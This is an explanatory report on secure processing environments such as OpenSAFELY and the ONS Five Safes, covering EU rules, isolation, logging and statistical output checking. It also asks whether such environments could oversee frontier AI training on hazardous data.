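# Secure processing environments as a model for overseeing the training of frontier AI

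## What a secure processing environment is and why it is proposed for AI training

A secure processing environment is a computer system in which approved outsiders analyse sensitive data without taking it away. The data holder (the body responsible for the data, which decides who may use it) supervises the work and checks every result before it leaves. Statistical offices and health services have run such systems for decades. More recently, people who study the risks of AI have proposed using them to control what AI models learn from.

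OpenSAFELY, a system for research on the records of family doctors in England, is a good example. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often patients on a certain drug have strokes. She writes a program on her own computer and tests it on randomly generated dummy data. She then submits it to OpenSAFELY, which runs it on the real records in the data centres where they are already stored, and lets her view the resulting tables and graphs there. If she wants to put a table in a paper, at least two trained people first check it for anything that might identify a patient. This description of the process comes from the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford University group behind OpenSAFELY. The records cover around 58 million people, according to NIHR ARC Oxford and Thames Valley's *Unlocking the value of health data in the midst of a pandemic*.

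Sending researchers a copy of patient records, the obvious alternative, can expose patients even if their names are removed, because the remaining details can often identify a person. Someone who knows a neighbour's age, village and date of operation may need nothing more. The Bennett Institute gives this as its reason for not providing large extracts even inside the secure system. There was also a political reason not to send copies, because earlier efforts to collect patient records in a central database and pass them on caused so much disquiet that 3 million people opted out of research use.

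### From locked rooms to a legal term

National statistical offices have the same problem with their census and business records. *Remote access issues*, a chapter in sdcTools' handbook on statistical confidentiality, explains that a file blurred enough to publish safely is too coarse for serious research. The offices first responded by having researchers travel to a room on site, where they worked on a computer with no internet connection and left with only what staff had checked. The US Census Bureau set up a pilot room of this kind in Boston with a February 1994 grant.

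Researchers disliked the travel, even in a country as small as the Netherlands, so some offices let them send in scripts, which staff checked, ran and checked again. This was slow for researchers and laborious for staff, because nobody could tell in advance which of a dozen scripts would be useful. Many offices then moved to remote desktops, where the researcher sees a picture of the session on her own screen while the data stay on the office's server. OpenSAFELY works more like the script system than a remote desktop, but software does much of the work that staff used to do by hand.

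The idea developed separately in health services. By the early 1990s, the British National Health Service was using the term "safe haven" for a physical place together with the rules for handling confidential patient information in it. In *Data Safe Havens in health research and healthcare*, Burton, Murtagh and colleagues (2015) found that the term had since come to mean such different things that two professionals could discuss safe havens and completely misunderstand each other without noticing. They also found that the most common kind of health data repository still released data to its users, and listed UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health and genetic data, as an example.

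Several names are now used for roughly the same arrangement, including "trusted research environment", "secure data environment", "data safe haven" and "data enclave". "Secure processing environment" is the term in European Union law. The Data Governance Act of 2022 (text on EUR-Lex) defines it as the physical or virtual environment, and the organisational means, that let its provider "determine and supervise all data processing actions". Those actions include displaying, storing, downloading and exporting data, and calculating derivative data through algorithms. On a plain reading, the last of these would cover training an AI model. The EU's later regulation on health data uses the same definition, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025).

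The law around the definition may soon change. A June 2026 draft, noyb's *5th compromise text Politico* (2026), would merge parts of the Act with an overlapping set of rules. The member states' governments agreed on their position on the wider reform that October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the reform is not yet law.

### The Five Safes

Most of these environments describe their rules with the Five Safes, a framework that began at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to a proposal made to the ONS board at the beginning of 2003 for a virtual research centre where academics could analyse confidential records. The proposal divided the problem into projects, people, settings and outputs, and by 2008 the ONS had added data as a fifth category. A New Zealand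 researcher suggested the name in the early 2010s. Several UK health research bodies adopted the framework in 2020, according to the government's summary, *The Five Safes Framework*.

Each "safe" is a question the data holder asks about a request. *The 'Five Safes'* (Stokes, 2017) describes the ONS's own practice, which gives a fair idea of what makes a request fail one of these questions.

- Safe projects: is this a proper use of the data? The ONS wants an ethical purpose, a clear public benefit and a commitment to publish. An insurer that wants to tune its prices and keep the findings to itself would fail.
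- Safe people: can the data holder trust these users to handle the data properly? An economist with an excellent project who has not passed the ONS's training assessment does not get in.
- Safe settings: how much protection does the place of work give? A request to take the file home on a laptop fails, since the ONS lab does not even allow email or a printer.
- Safe data: is the level of detail right for the question? A request for names fails outright. A request for exact dates of birth ought to fail too, if age bands would do.
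- Safe outputs: could the results expose somebody? Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, give the example of a table from which a reader could learn that a single female accountant from Cornwall had died of a new Covid variant.

The word "safe" is misleading. Green and Ritchie insist that the five "safes" are scales, and that a data holder can loosen one by tightening another. If the ONS publishes a dataset openly online, it can't control who uses it or how, so all the protection has to come from removing detail from the data. It may need to remove little more than the names if it keeps the same dataset in a secure facility, vets the users and checks their results by hand.

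Adopting the framework therefore proves very little. Green and Ritchie mention a UK government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they call meaningless. A data holder could answer all five questions badly, for example by saying that no ethics review is needed or that it only gives the data to people it trusts. Some critics have called the framework a box-ticking exercise. Green and Ritchie reply that it can be, but that the fault then lies with whoever implements it. More important for applying the framework to AI, they restrict themselves to research uses such as statistics, because operational uses, in which they include AI modelling, present "different challenges".

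### One project from start to finish

The stages are much the same everywhere, so the stroke researcher can serve for all of them.

A researcher applies twice, once for herself and once for the project. At the Office for National Statistics, the personal application requires a qualification or research experience, a training course with a final assessment, consent to having her details on a public list, and a signed promise of confidentiality. To get any data, she must also write a proposal that names the sources she needs and argues that the project would benefit the public. A panel of experts from across the office reviews the proposal, as does an ethics committee where appropriate. The office rejects the proposal if either is dissatisfied.

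Depending on the design, either the researcher or only her code then enters the environment. At the ONS, Stokes explains, the researcher works on the office's system while monitoring software records every keystroke and mouse-click. OpenSAFELY instead runs the researcher's code for her and publicly records who requested the run and when. She reads the summary results in a viewing tool called Airlock. The word "airlock" has also become a general term for the controlled point through which files enter or leave an environment.

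Suppose she now wants three tables for a paper. She first has to check them for disclosure herself, then fill in a form explaining what each file shows and what she has done to protect the people in it. Two checkers review the files independently of her, and each marks every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. If a checker asks for a change, she makes it and submits again. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most checks take under 30 minutes, and that researchers get most requests back in fewer than seven days. These times are for tables and graphs, which a person can read.

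Green and Ritchie's questions about safe projects include what happens to the data when a project closes, so a careful data holder settles this before the work begins. Our researcher never had a copy of the records, so she has none to delete. She must make her code public once she shares results. OpenSAFELY permanently logs all the code that ran against patient data for her project and every output that left the environment.

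### Training runs, weights and compute

A current AI model is a very long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. In a training run, a computer feeds the model examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The model's abilities come from the examples rather than being written in by hand. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model and alter it without the training data.

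"Compute" means the computing power that all this takes. The most capable models, known as frontier models, need a lot of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for "large-scale" at thousands of specialised AI chips running for multiple months.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four features that make compute attractive to regulators and that the other ingredients of AI lack. Outsiders can detect large collections of chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them to particular buyers, anyone can count them and estimate how much computation they perform, and their supply chain has only a few bottlenecks. By contrast, a person can copy a dataset or a file of model weights in an afternoon and leave the original in place.

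But a regulator who counts chips learns only how big a training run was, not what data went into it. For some dangers, the data matter a great deal. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites this among several early results supporting the view that data on human-infecting pathogens are important to models that could help design worse pathogens.

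This is where the secure environment looks attractive. It is a way of controlling the place where data and computation meet. If certain data exist only in one place, and every program that touches them has to run there, then the people in charge of the place can see which programs used which data, and can stop a result at the door. Bloomfield and colleagues propose exactly this for training on hazardous biological data, and point to OpenSAFELY and similar systems as evidence that the approach can grow without ruining the research. They concede that none of that evidence comes from large-scale training runs, which might need special computing clusters or a partnership with one of the big cloud companies. (Ritchie and colleagues, who write for the managers of these environments, leave large language models aside as less suitable for development there.)

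### Three aims

People who connect secure environments with AI training mean at least three different things, which are easy to confuse.

One goal is to protect the people described in the data, which is what the environments were built for. This protection fails if a table or a model lets someone learn a fact about a particular patient. Models add a new risk because they can retain individual training records closely enough for someone to recover them.

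Another aim is to keep dangerous data out of models that circulate. For example, a file of laboratory measurements might show which mutations help a virus escape immunity. The file may contain no patient data, but the worry is what a model could do after training on it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that developers check where their training data came from and leave restricted pathogen sequences out. Bloomfield and colleagues would sort pathogen data into five tiers of risk when it is created and restrict access to the top tiers, so that careless or malicious developers couldn't include it. Approved scientists could still train models on the restricted data inside the environment, but the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous data could not leave.

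The remaining aim is to prove to a verifier what a developer trained. A verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator or a rival state, that has no reason to take the developer's word. Writing on this draws its precedents from arms control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) mentions the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and START, and calls the operator of a computing cluster a "Prover" who must show that no undeclared work ran on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scenario in which developers use special hardware to attest how much compute each new model's training run took and whether it included particular types of data.

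An environment can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the virus measurements were held in an environment with OpenSAFELY's style of output check, the checkers would look for information that could identify patients and find none. They could then approve the release of a list of dangerous mutations, unless they had also been trained to recognise one. European law has a similar gap. The Data Governance Act ties its definition of a secure processing environment to interests such as data subjects' rights, intellectual property and commercial confidentiality, and its chapter on public-sector data excludes data protected on grounds of public security or defence.

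Proof to a verifier is even further from what an ordinary secure environment provides, because the distrusted party is different. In an ordinary secure environment, the data holder runs the system and monitors a visiting researcher. In frontier training, the developer typically has the data and controls the computers, and is also the party under suspicion. Logs it keeps on its own machines therefore give a verifier no more assurance than its word. Even accurate logs would not be enough, since the developer could have done other computing in another building. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the checking of declared computing from the search for undeclared computing, and they treat hidden data centres as a distinct problem.

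Proving that a developer trained on exactly the data it declared would also not rule out that the data included the virus measurements, or that the model had memorised somebody's medical history. Checking can even undermine secrecy, because an outsider who inspects data and weights closely enough to verify them may be able to steal them. Baker and colleagues treat protection against such theft as a requirement for any scheme that rival states would accept.

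## How people, code and data enter, and what the environment blocks

A secure processing environment has to let in people, records and software without letting the records out. The European Health Data Space Regulation, number 2025/327 (European Union, 2025), is meant to open health records across the Union to research, and its Article 73 sets rules for these environments. Researchers may see individual records only inside one, and the environment must have a list of named users, individual logins, state-of-the-art protection against copying, logs, regular audits and a review of everything that users download.

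The regulation came into force in March 2025 and starts to apply in March 2027, but the rules on research use, including Article 73, apply only from 26 March 2029. The European Commission has until March 2027 to set the technical details. *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) lists many requirements to help the Commission do this. It was written for TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project preparing for the regulation, and finished in February 2026. The list isn't binding, but it is a good guide to what people who run such environments think is feasible and where they disagree with the law.

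### People and records

Suppose the stroke researcher now wants to train a model that spots strokes in brain scans. The regulation splits the data holder's job. Hospitals and registries supply the records, and a national "health data access body" decides who may use them and what may leave the environment. Her application to the access body must name everyone who would have access, explain the purpose and expected benefit, and list the software and computing power she needs. The access body checks that she is qualified. It must also consider risks to national defence and public security, so it has grounds to refuse a dangerous project even if the project wouldn't invade anyone's privacy.

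If it approves, it issues a permit, and only the people named on the permit get in. Lehväslaiho and colleagues want proof of identity as reliable as turning up in person with an official document, plus a second check besides the password at each login. They point to an existing European login service that can confirm someone still has a research post at their institution. These checks keep out strangers and people who have changed jobs, but they can't stop an approved user from misbehaving or lending her login to a colleague. Borrowed credentials have already been a problem at UK Biobank.

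The access body also decides how much detail she gets. It has to supply anonymous data if that is enough for her purpose. If she can show that it isn't, she gets records in which codes replace the names, and the key to the codes stays with the access body or a trusted third party. Staff can link and trim the records in a separate secure environment before they pass the result to hers. Trimming limits the damage from any later leak, because the removed details can't leak from her environment. But trimming works better for a narrow question about one drug than for machine learning, where the researcher often can't say beforehand which details will help.

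She might also want to add scans that she already has. Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* that she may combine them with the coded records only if the permit expressly allows it, because someone could match those records against a list of names. The rule doesn't cover what a researcher already knows about people, such as her neighbours.

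The access body has three months to decide and can take three more. Once the hospitals have delivered the records, it has another two months to make them available. She could therefore wait eight months without anyone missing a deadline, plus however long the hospitals take. Staffing may be a tighter limit than these deadlines. Lehväslaiho and colleagues cite an estimate from the Finnish computing centre CSC that member states would have to hire 10,000 people to match across the Union the rate at which Finland's permit authority handled applications by hand in 2024.

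### Software and pre-trained models

The researcher needs to bring in her own code and the public software packages it relies on. She probably also wants a model that someone else has trained on ordinary images, since adapting one takes far less data than training one from scratch.

Lehväslaiho and colleagues would ideally put no limits on imports. They argue that research tools are often so new that only the researchers can judge or install them. The operator should therefore assume that any program might be harmful, and confine the damage to the workspace of the person who imported it. At worst, that person loses their latest results and the operator builds them a new workspace. An operator that rents its machines from a public cloud company may not trust the underlying layers enough for this, and might have to restrict what users install. Operators are working on a shared procedure for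 checking imports, which was still a draft in February 2026.

Confinement stops a software package from sending patient records to a server abroad, because the package has no outside connection to use. It doesn't stop a package from corrupting the analysis, or from hiding records in a results file that the researcher then unknowingly asks to export. Whoever checks the results would have to catch the hidden records.

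Pre-trained models raise a different problem, one that matters more for overseeing AI. The weights she imports have already been trained somewhere else. The operator can scan the file for malicious software, but the scan won't show which data shaped the weights. Even a perfect record of her training run would therefore cover only the last stage of the model's training. To vouch for all the model's training data, the operator would have to forbid imported weights or get an equally good record of the earlier stages.

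### Closed workspaces

Each project has its own workspace, with no open connection to the internet or to other projects. Researchers normally reach it through a remote desktop, as in all 15 working European environments that Lehväslaiho and colleagues list. Under their specification, copy-and-paste and file transfer between that desktop and the researcher's own computer are off by default, and only the access body may relax these restrictions.

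Her programs are isolated in layers. They run inside a simulated computer, on a closed network, on a physical machine. If a program breaks out of the simulated computer, the network should still contain it. But no further layer sits beneath the physical machine, so whoever runs it could in principle get at the data. The specification only recommends that administrators stay away from the data, because they sometimes need access to fix things. That access requires explicit authorisation and a time limit, and the operator must monitor them more closely than usual. Public clouds raise a further concern, because a foreign law such as the US CLOUD Act may apply to the company that owns the machines.

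A researcher who can see the records on screen can also photograph them or write them down. Lehväslaiho and colleagues call the display the least secure part of the system and see no foolproof technical fix. They warn that adding restrictions can backfire, because irritated users will copy things off the screen rather than use the official channel. The regulation relies on penalties instead. A user who extracts personal data from the environment, or tries to work out who a patient is, risks a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

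How much this matters depends on how much information the secret contains. At a thousand numbers per screen, a model with a billion weights would fill a million screens, which makes stealing it with a phone camera impractical, whereas a short list of dangerous mutations would fit on a sticky note. An isolated desktop is therefore much better at preventing the theft of a trained model than the leak of a hazardous fact that a user has read.

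### What the logs show

Article 73 requires logs of access to the environment and activities in it to be kept for as long as auditors need them to check all the processing. Access logs must be kept for at least a year. Lehväslaiho and colleagues distinguish an access log (who used which service, and when), a transfer log (what went in or out) and an activity log (everything the user did in between).

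They support the access and transfer logs and argue hard against the activity log. They say it violates the privacy of researchers who have already passed the access body's checks, and that it produces huge amounts of data that are very difficult to analyse. It might not even work, since a graphical program can do almost anything with the data in its memory without leaving a sensible trace. They know of very few services that log at this level, though the Office for National Statistics, with its keystroke monitoring, is one. (They aren't entirely consistent about it. Their own requirements for remote desktops include logging the "actions performed during the session".)

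Their argument is reasonable for hospital research, where the main danger is that records leave. They propose to address this by storing a copy of every exported file for a long time, in case suspicions arise later. For AI training, the activity log matters most. The access log might show that the researcher logged in on Tuesday, and the transfer log might show that she brought in a pre-trained model and took out a file of results, but neither would show which scans her training program read. A keystroke log wouldn't show this very clearly either. A useful record would list each program that ran, the exact version of its code and the data it used. OpenSAFELY publishes something close to this.

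### Running code on records the researcher never sees

Researchers using OpenSAFELY work only with dummy data. According to the RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023), OpenSAFELY runs only code that it can fetch from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, so researchers can't run private scripts. OpenSAFELY then packs the code into a container, a bundle of the program and the other software it needs, and sends the container to run on the real records.

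If the program fails, the researcher can't look at the record that caused the failure. She gets a log file of the program's messages, which she reads in Airlock. According to the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025), Airlock runs in a browser on a remote desktop on a secure server. On that desktop she can see output from her programs, but no patient records.

Because the researcher wrote the code without seeing real data, it can't reveal anything about a patient, and OpenSAFELY can safely publish it. Anyone can also read its *Event log*. An entry from 12 September 2025 shows a University of Bristol project on events following Covid-19, with the user's name, the start time to the second and a count of 836 out of 896 jobs. The log also shows failed runs. The public dashboard links the jobs to the code that ran.

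Suppose somebody accuses the researcher of looking up her neighbour. With an ordinary remote desktop and the usual logs, the operator can show when she was connected and that no file about the neighbour left the environment, but not that she didn't look. With OpenSAFELY, the accuser can read every program she ran and check whether any of them picked out a single patient. Researchers can reach the records only through these programs, so if none did, that is good evidence that she never looked. An outsider could check in the same way whether an AI model was trained on the virus data, given a complete list of the training programs and the files each one read.

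OpenSAFELY compiles its own log, so an outsider has to trust that the log is complete and that the published code is the code that ran. That trust seems reasonable for a health research service with little to gain from cheating, but not for an AI developer under suspicion. Some proposals would therefore have the chips sign statements about what they ran. Outside audits would help a little, but Lehväslaiho and colleagues propose a minimum of only one every three years, and a training run can finish in months. A company might also refuse to publish its training code, although it could show the code to an inspector.

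The European specification nevertheless leans towards remote desktops, which give weaker evidence of what users did. Every environment must offer one, while an interface for submitting programs from outside is optional. The specification acknowledges that non-interactive access can be more secure, and that a system of queries and replies can record both unequivocally. It still requires the desktop, on the grounds that researchers in practically all cases have to see the data and reorganise it before they can analyse it. OpenSAFELY is a counterexample, at least for statistical work on family doctors' records. It is much less clear whether people could develop a large AI model that way, without ever looking at a training example.

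### Processors for training

Training a model on brain scans takes graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and secure environments have historically struggled to connect to them, as DARE UK's *Research Exemplars* explains. According to Madge's *FRIDGE*, secure environments lack supercomputer hardware and are expensive to expand, while supercomputers are shared machines, built for speed, with few controls on the data that enter or leave. TEHDAS2's predecessor recommended that secure environments be able to use both supercomputers and graphics processors for AI. Lehväslaiho and colleagues repeat this recommendation and briefly mention that the environments may have to run large language models and AI agents.

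They also describe a system at CSC that sends single jobs from a secure desktop to a supercomputer:

1. The researcher submits a job, which goes into a queue that other users can't see.
2. When its turn comes, the system copies her encrypted files to one machine reserved for the job, then cuts off all access to that machine.
3. The program runs.
4. The system deletes the decrypted inputs, encrypts the results, sends them back to her project and resets the machine.

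In February 2026, the first test users were trying out a single machine with no connections. The isolation is strict, but such a machine can't take part in a large training run, where many machines constantly exchange results.

FRIDGE, a project at the Alan Turing Institute in London, isolates a group of computers instead. *FRIDGE* (O'Reilly, 2026) explains that the supercomputer's host, in Cambridge or Bristol, first seals off part of the machine from the internet and from its other users. The host then hands control of that part to the organisation that runs the secure environment. That organisation sets up the computers under its own rules and links them to the rest of its system through a secure tunnel. The project plans to show that this works on three large health datasets, one containing 170,000 brain scans from 40,000 patients.

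The weakness is again the hardware's owner, the host, which agrees not to look inside the sealed part but technically still could. O'Reilly concedes that this may not be good enough for highly sensitive data. A follow-up project is testing processors that would hide the data even from the host.

Cambridge's supercomputer has 1,024 graphics processors, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*, and a secure project would get only some of them. A call from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, gives an idea of an ordinary share, though it was not specific to sensitive data. It offered each project 10,000 processor-hours on a national AI supercomputer, to use within three months, which is enough to keep four or five processors busy around the clock.

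A training run using two thousand chips for two months, near the bottom of what Baker and colleagues call large-scale, would take almost three million chip-hours, about 300 times the UKRI allocation. The whole Cambridge machine would supply only about 2.2 million chip-hours in three months, even if it did nothing else. These comparisons are rough because chips differ in speed.

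## How staff check statistical results before they leave

Researchers use secure environments to produce work they can publish, so some results have to leave. Checking them is the last chance to catch a leak, and any plan to let trained models out would need a comparable check. Staff have decades of practice checking tables and graphs and have developed fairly precise rules for them.

### How a table gives somebody away

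Statistics Netherlands' *Guidelines for microdata environment output* (2026) illustrate the problem with an invented town called Zuiderwijk aan Zee. A researcher counts its households by income and number of children:

| Income | 1–3 children | 4–10 children | 11–20 children | More than 20 children | All households |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32 | 28 | 10 | 1 | 71 |
| Middle | 64 | 48 | 16 | 0 | 128 |
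| High | 84 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 122 |
| All incomes | 180 | 104 | 36 | 1 | 321 |

The table contains no names. But everyone in town knows which family has more than 20 children, and anyone who sees the table learns that this family is in the lowest income class.

Blanking out the 1 doesn't hide it, because a reader can subtract 32, 28 and 10 from the low-income total of 71. The researcher could blank out the entire columns for 11–20 and more than 20 children, or merge them into one column for more than ten children, with 11, 16 and 10 households. Ritchie (2023) explains in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, a manual for researchers and checkers, that British training recommends merging. A researcher who has merged categories in one table will probably use the same ones in her other tables, which leaves fewer mismatched totals for a reader to subtract.

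### Small counts and large ones

Checkers look first for statistics based on only a few people. If a cell in a table describes one person, it may reveal something about them. If it describes two, either can subtract their own figure to learn the other's. Three is therefore the lowest defensible minimum, and even that assumes that no two of the three share their figures. According to Ritchie, most organisations now require 5 or 10, to leave a margin for error. Statistics Netherlands requires 10. The exact number is a matter of preference, and a data holder might demand 100 for some datasets, mainly to signal that they are sensitive.

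Large counts can also reveal personal information. Another table from Zuiderwijk covers drug use among 417 residents aged 18 to 21. It lists 28 who use only soft drugs and 389 who use hard drugs, and the researcher has blanked out the number who use none. But 28 and 389 add up to 417, so the parent of any 19-year-old in town can tell that their child uses drugs. To prevent this, Statistics Netherlands doesn't allow any cell to hold more than 90% of its row or column, a limit this table breaks because 389 is 93% of the row.

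Some zeros in a table are harmless because anyone could have predicted them, such as a count showing that no patient over 80 has a living parent. Maximum and minimum values usually belong to one identifiable person or firm, so the Dutch office withholds them unless they are known in advance by logic alone.

### Two safe tables that are unsafe together

Suppose the stroke researcher reports that 41 patients at a clinic take a certain drug and that 12 of them had a stroke. In another table, she leaves out patients over 90 and reports that 11 of 40 had a stroke. Every count is at least ten, but the second table omits exactly one patient, who must have had a stroke. Anyone who knows which of the clinic's patients is over 90 and takes the drug can work out that this person had a stroke.

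This is called differencing, and it works with averages too. In Ritchie's example, the 16 residents of a village earn £49,125 on average. The researcher drops the highest earner as an outlier and gets an average of £32,400 for the other 15. Multiplying out gives totals of £786,000 and £486,000, so the highest earner makes £300,000.

Differencing is hard to catch because a checker would have to compare each new table with every earlier one, including other people's. Statistics Netherlands leaves this to the researcher, who must check her results against everything already released, even by other projects and institutions. That seems optimistic. Ritchie thinks the danger is mostly between tables from the same project, because separate teams select and prepare their data too differently for their tables to be comparable, but he concedes there is very little evidence either way. A higher minimum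 count helps somewhat, since two large groups are less likely to differ by exactly one person.

### When one firm dominates a total

For sums of money, counting contributors isn't enough. Suppose ten firms in a region invested £100 million between them. One invested £70 million, another £25 million, and the remaining eight only £5 million together. The cell passes the minimum count, but the second firm can subtract its own £25 million from the total and conclude that the first firm invested at most £75 million, which is only 7% too high.

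The p% rule is designed to prevent such a close guess. Call the total T and the two largest contributions x₁ and x₂. The total is unsafe if

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

With p = 10, the left side is 5 and the right side is 7, so the checker withholds the cell. The left side equals the second firm's error when it guesses, so the rule requires even the best-informed single competitor to be off by at least p%.

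Data holders also use simpler tests. Statistics Netherlands withholds a total if one contributor accounts for more than half of it. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, describe a tool called acro that by default applies the p% rule with p = 10, and also requires the two largest contributors to make up less than 90% of the total. (They word the p% rule a little more strictly, leaving out the three largest contributions instead of two.) The tests can disagree, as these totals of 100 from ten firms show:

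| Largest, second, other eight together | Largest at most 50% | Two largest under 90% | p% rule, p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 25, 5 | fails | fails | fails |
| 60, 20, 20 | fails | passes | passes |
| 48, 48, 4 | passes | fails | fails |

Staff applying the Dutch test would therefore release the total in the bottom row, although either of the big firms could work out the other's investment to within about 8%. Staff would block the total in the middle row, where the second firm's guess would be off by a third.

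### Regressions and graphs

Regression results are much less risky because each estimate combines all the records. A regression might estimate, for example, how much each extra year of age raises the chance of a stroke. Checkers mainly confirm that the researcher had at least ten more records than quantities to estimate. A model with 74 records and two estimates passes easily, with a difference of 72. If there were 12 records and 12 estimates, the model would fit every record exactly, and anyone who knew a patient's other details could calculate that patient's outcome. Statistics Netherlands also refuses to release residuals, the gaps between the model's predictions and the real values, because each one belongs to a single person.

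Graphs mostly follow the rules for the numbers they display, because a bar that stands for three patients is no safer to release than a table cell that contains a 3.

### One request through the airlock

Suppose the stroke researcher works in the Dutch environment and wants to take out a table of strokes by age and drug. She fills in a standard form that states the table's purpose, source files and population, how it relates to her earlier results, and whether it meets the rules. She gives the number of people behind every percentage. If her table shows sums for hospitals or firms, she also supplies the largest contribution to each cell in a separate file, which the checkers read but never release. They need this file because the total alone doesn't show whether one contributor dominates it. She may not hide rows or columns in a spreadsheet. The checkers don't review her table if the form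 is incomplete.

Two checkers then review the researcher's output. They know the rules but usually not her subject or dataset, so they rely on her explanation. Statistics Netherlands aims for outputs that a checker can review in an hour, charges more for larger ones, and promises to check a normal request within three working days. The ONS also has two people check each output independently, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*, which describes a trial there. The second checker repeats the first one's work to guard against mistakes or leniency.

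If the checkers hold back all or part of the researcher's request, they send her a report explaining why, as DARE UK's *SACRO* (2024) sets out. If they object to a cell that describes six patients, for example, she would normally merge two age bands and resubmit the table. But if her paper depends on those six patients, she can ask for an exception. Under the approach Ritchie recommends, she must show that the table doesn't expose anyone and that the detail matters to her research, and she must ask only rarely. If she and the checker still disagree, the checker decides.

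### Fixed rules or judgement

Some data holders use what checkers call a rules-based system, in which a cell must contain at least ten people to leave, without exception. In a principles-based system, ten is only the default, and either the researcher or the checker can argue for a different number.

With fixed rules, researchers know in advance what will pass, staff need little training, and a computer can do the checking automatically. *Quantitative Data*, a guide to output checking, describes fixed rules as a good fit for official statistics, where consistency from year to year matters, and for services that run a researcher's code and send back the results.

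Choosing the minimum is difficult because a low one lets risky tables through and a high one blocks harmless ones. Ritchie points out that the minimum can be stricter in a system that allows exceptions, because a researcher with a good reason can still get a table below it approved. The checker can also refuse a table that meets every rule, for example because the patients would be unusually easy to recognise.

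A graph of hourly wages by age in Ritchie's guide shows how the approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Each dot is one person, and one 19-year-old in the 2002 data appears to earn about £70 an hour. A rule requiring ten people per point would block the graph. Ritchie instead asks how someone could identify the 19-year-old, finds no likely way, and would release the graph. That seems reasonable for a large anonymous survey, but it depends on the checker thinking of the ways someone could be identified. The 19-year-old might be a professional footballer, as Ritchie acknowledges, and a teammate who knew about the survey could make a good guess at who it was.

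Relying on judgement also takes more training, and two checkers may reach different decisions. The evidence that such disagreement is rarely a problem is thin. The ONS, which developed the approach, employed around twenty checkers over seven years and found only slight differences between them. In one case, five of them all reached the same conclusion about the same researcher's output.

According to *Quantitative Data*, all the major British environments for social science and public health use judgement rather than fixed rules, except in Northern Ireland. The Dutch office is in between. Its rules are deliberately cautious, and anyone who wants an exception has to make a strong case for it. Fixed rules are easier for a distrustful outsider to verify, which matters more in AI oversight than in health research. The outsider can reapply a rule to see whether the checker followed it, but has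 to take a judgement largely on trust.

### Software that does the routine checks

Most requests need no judgement in either system. Ritchie estimates that 90% are routine, 9% need some human thought, and 1% involve a statistic that nobody has assessed before. A British project called SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) developed the acro tool to take over the routine checks.

The tool checks the researcher's table as she makes it. She types her usual command with "acro" in front of it, and gets back the table along with a list of the cells that failed a test and the reasons. At this stage the tool still has access to the underlying records. If a program received only the finished table, someone would have to explain what each number meant, which can take longer than checking by hand.

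Preen and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a table of average grants, with six years and four types of grant. Seven of the 24 cells failed, six because they had fewer than ten contributors and one because it failed the p% rule despite having enough contributors. The researcher can have the tool blank out such cells, or request an exception and give a reason. The checker then opens her results in a viewer that highlights the problem cells, and has to write a comment to overrule a recommendation.

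A pass means only that the table met the minimum tests, and a human still decides whether to release it. The tool doesn't check for differencing, because it examines each table separately. It refers any type of result it doesn't support to the human checker. A companion package, SACRO-ML, tests trained models, as Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*.

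Trials so far have shown more about installing the tool than about its accuracy. The ONS had £46,760 and 14 months to try it. DARE UK, the British programme that funded the trial, reported early on that the Python version worked there, but that the versions for R and Stata, two statistical packages, had compatibility problems. In *Testing SACRO in the wild*, Green describes similar trouble elsewhere, including a well-established Stata command that the tool couldn't interpret until users split it into two steps.

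In 2026 DARE UK announced the final reports of six trials of new technology for secure environments, including the ONS trial. The announcement lists governance and coordination as particular barriers to wider use, and gives no figures for time saved or risky tables missed. Even so, according to *Quantitative Data*, all of Britain's secure facilities for social science and most of those for public health plan to adopt SACRO.

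### Workload, refusals and mistakes

The vast majority of Britain's secure environments, which include around 100 for health data, still rely on manual checks, according to *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026). The ONS alone had 868 active projects in July 2026.

Figures for the number of results checked are harder to find. An earlier ONS research lab handled about 2,500 requests a year at its peak, or ten every working day. If two checkers each spent half an hour to an hour on a request, roughly the time OpenSAFELY reports and the Dutch office aims for, the work would need one and a half to three full-time staff. That seems a small number for a national statistics office, but the staff must be skilled, and Smith, Albashir and colleagues, in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, call manual checking a major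 bottleneck.

Staff at the ONS lab believed that they refused about 5% of requests, but they kept no figures. There seem to be no published figures on how often checkers release a result that identifies someone. Such mistakes are hard to count because they are usually discovered only if somebody recognises a person in a published table and reports it. A data holder could add deliberately flawed tables to the queue and count how many the checkers approved. Without a test like that, it's hard to say how reliable the check is, even for the simplest results.

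### What the checks take for granted

The procedure depends on results being small. A table for a paper might contain a few dozen numbers, so a checker can consider each one. Reading a model with a billion weights at one number per second would take more than 30 years.

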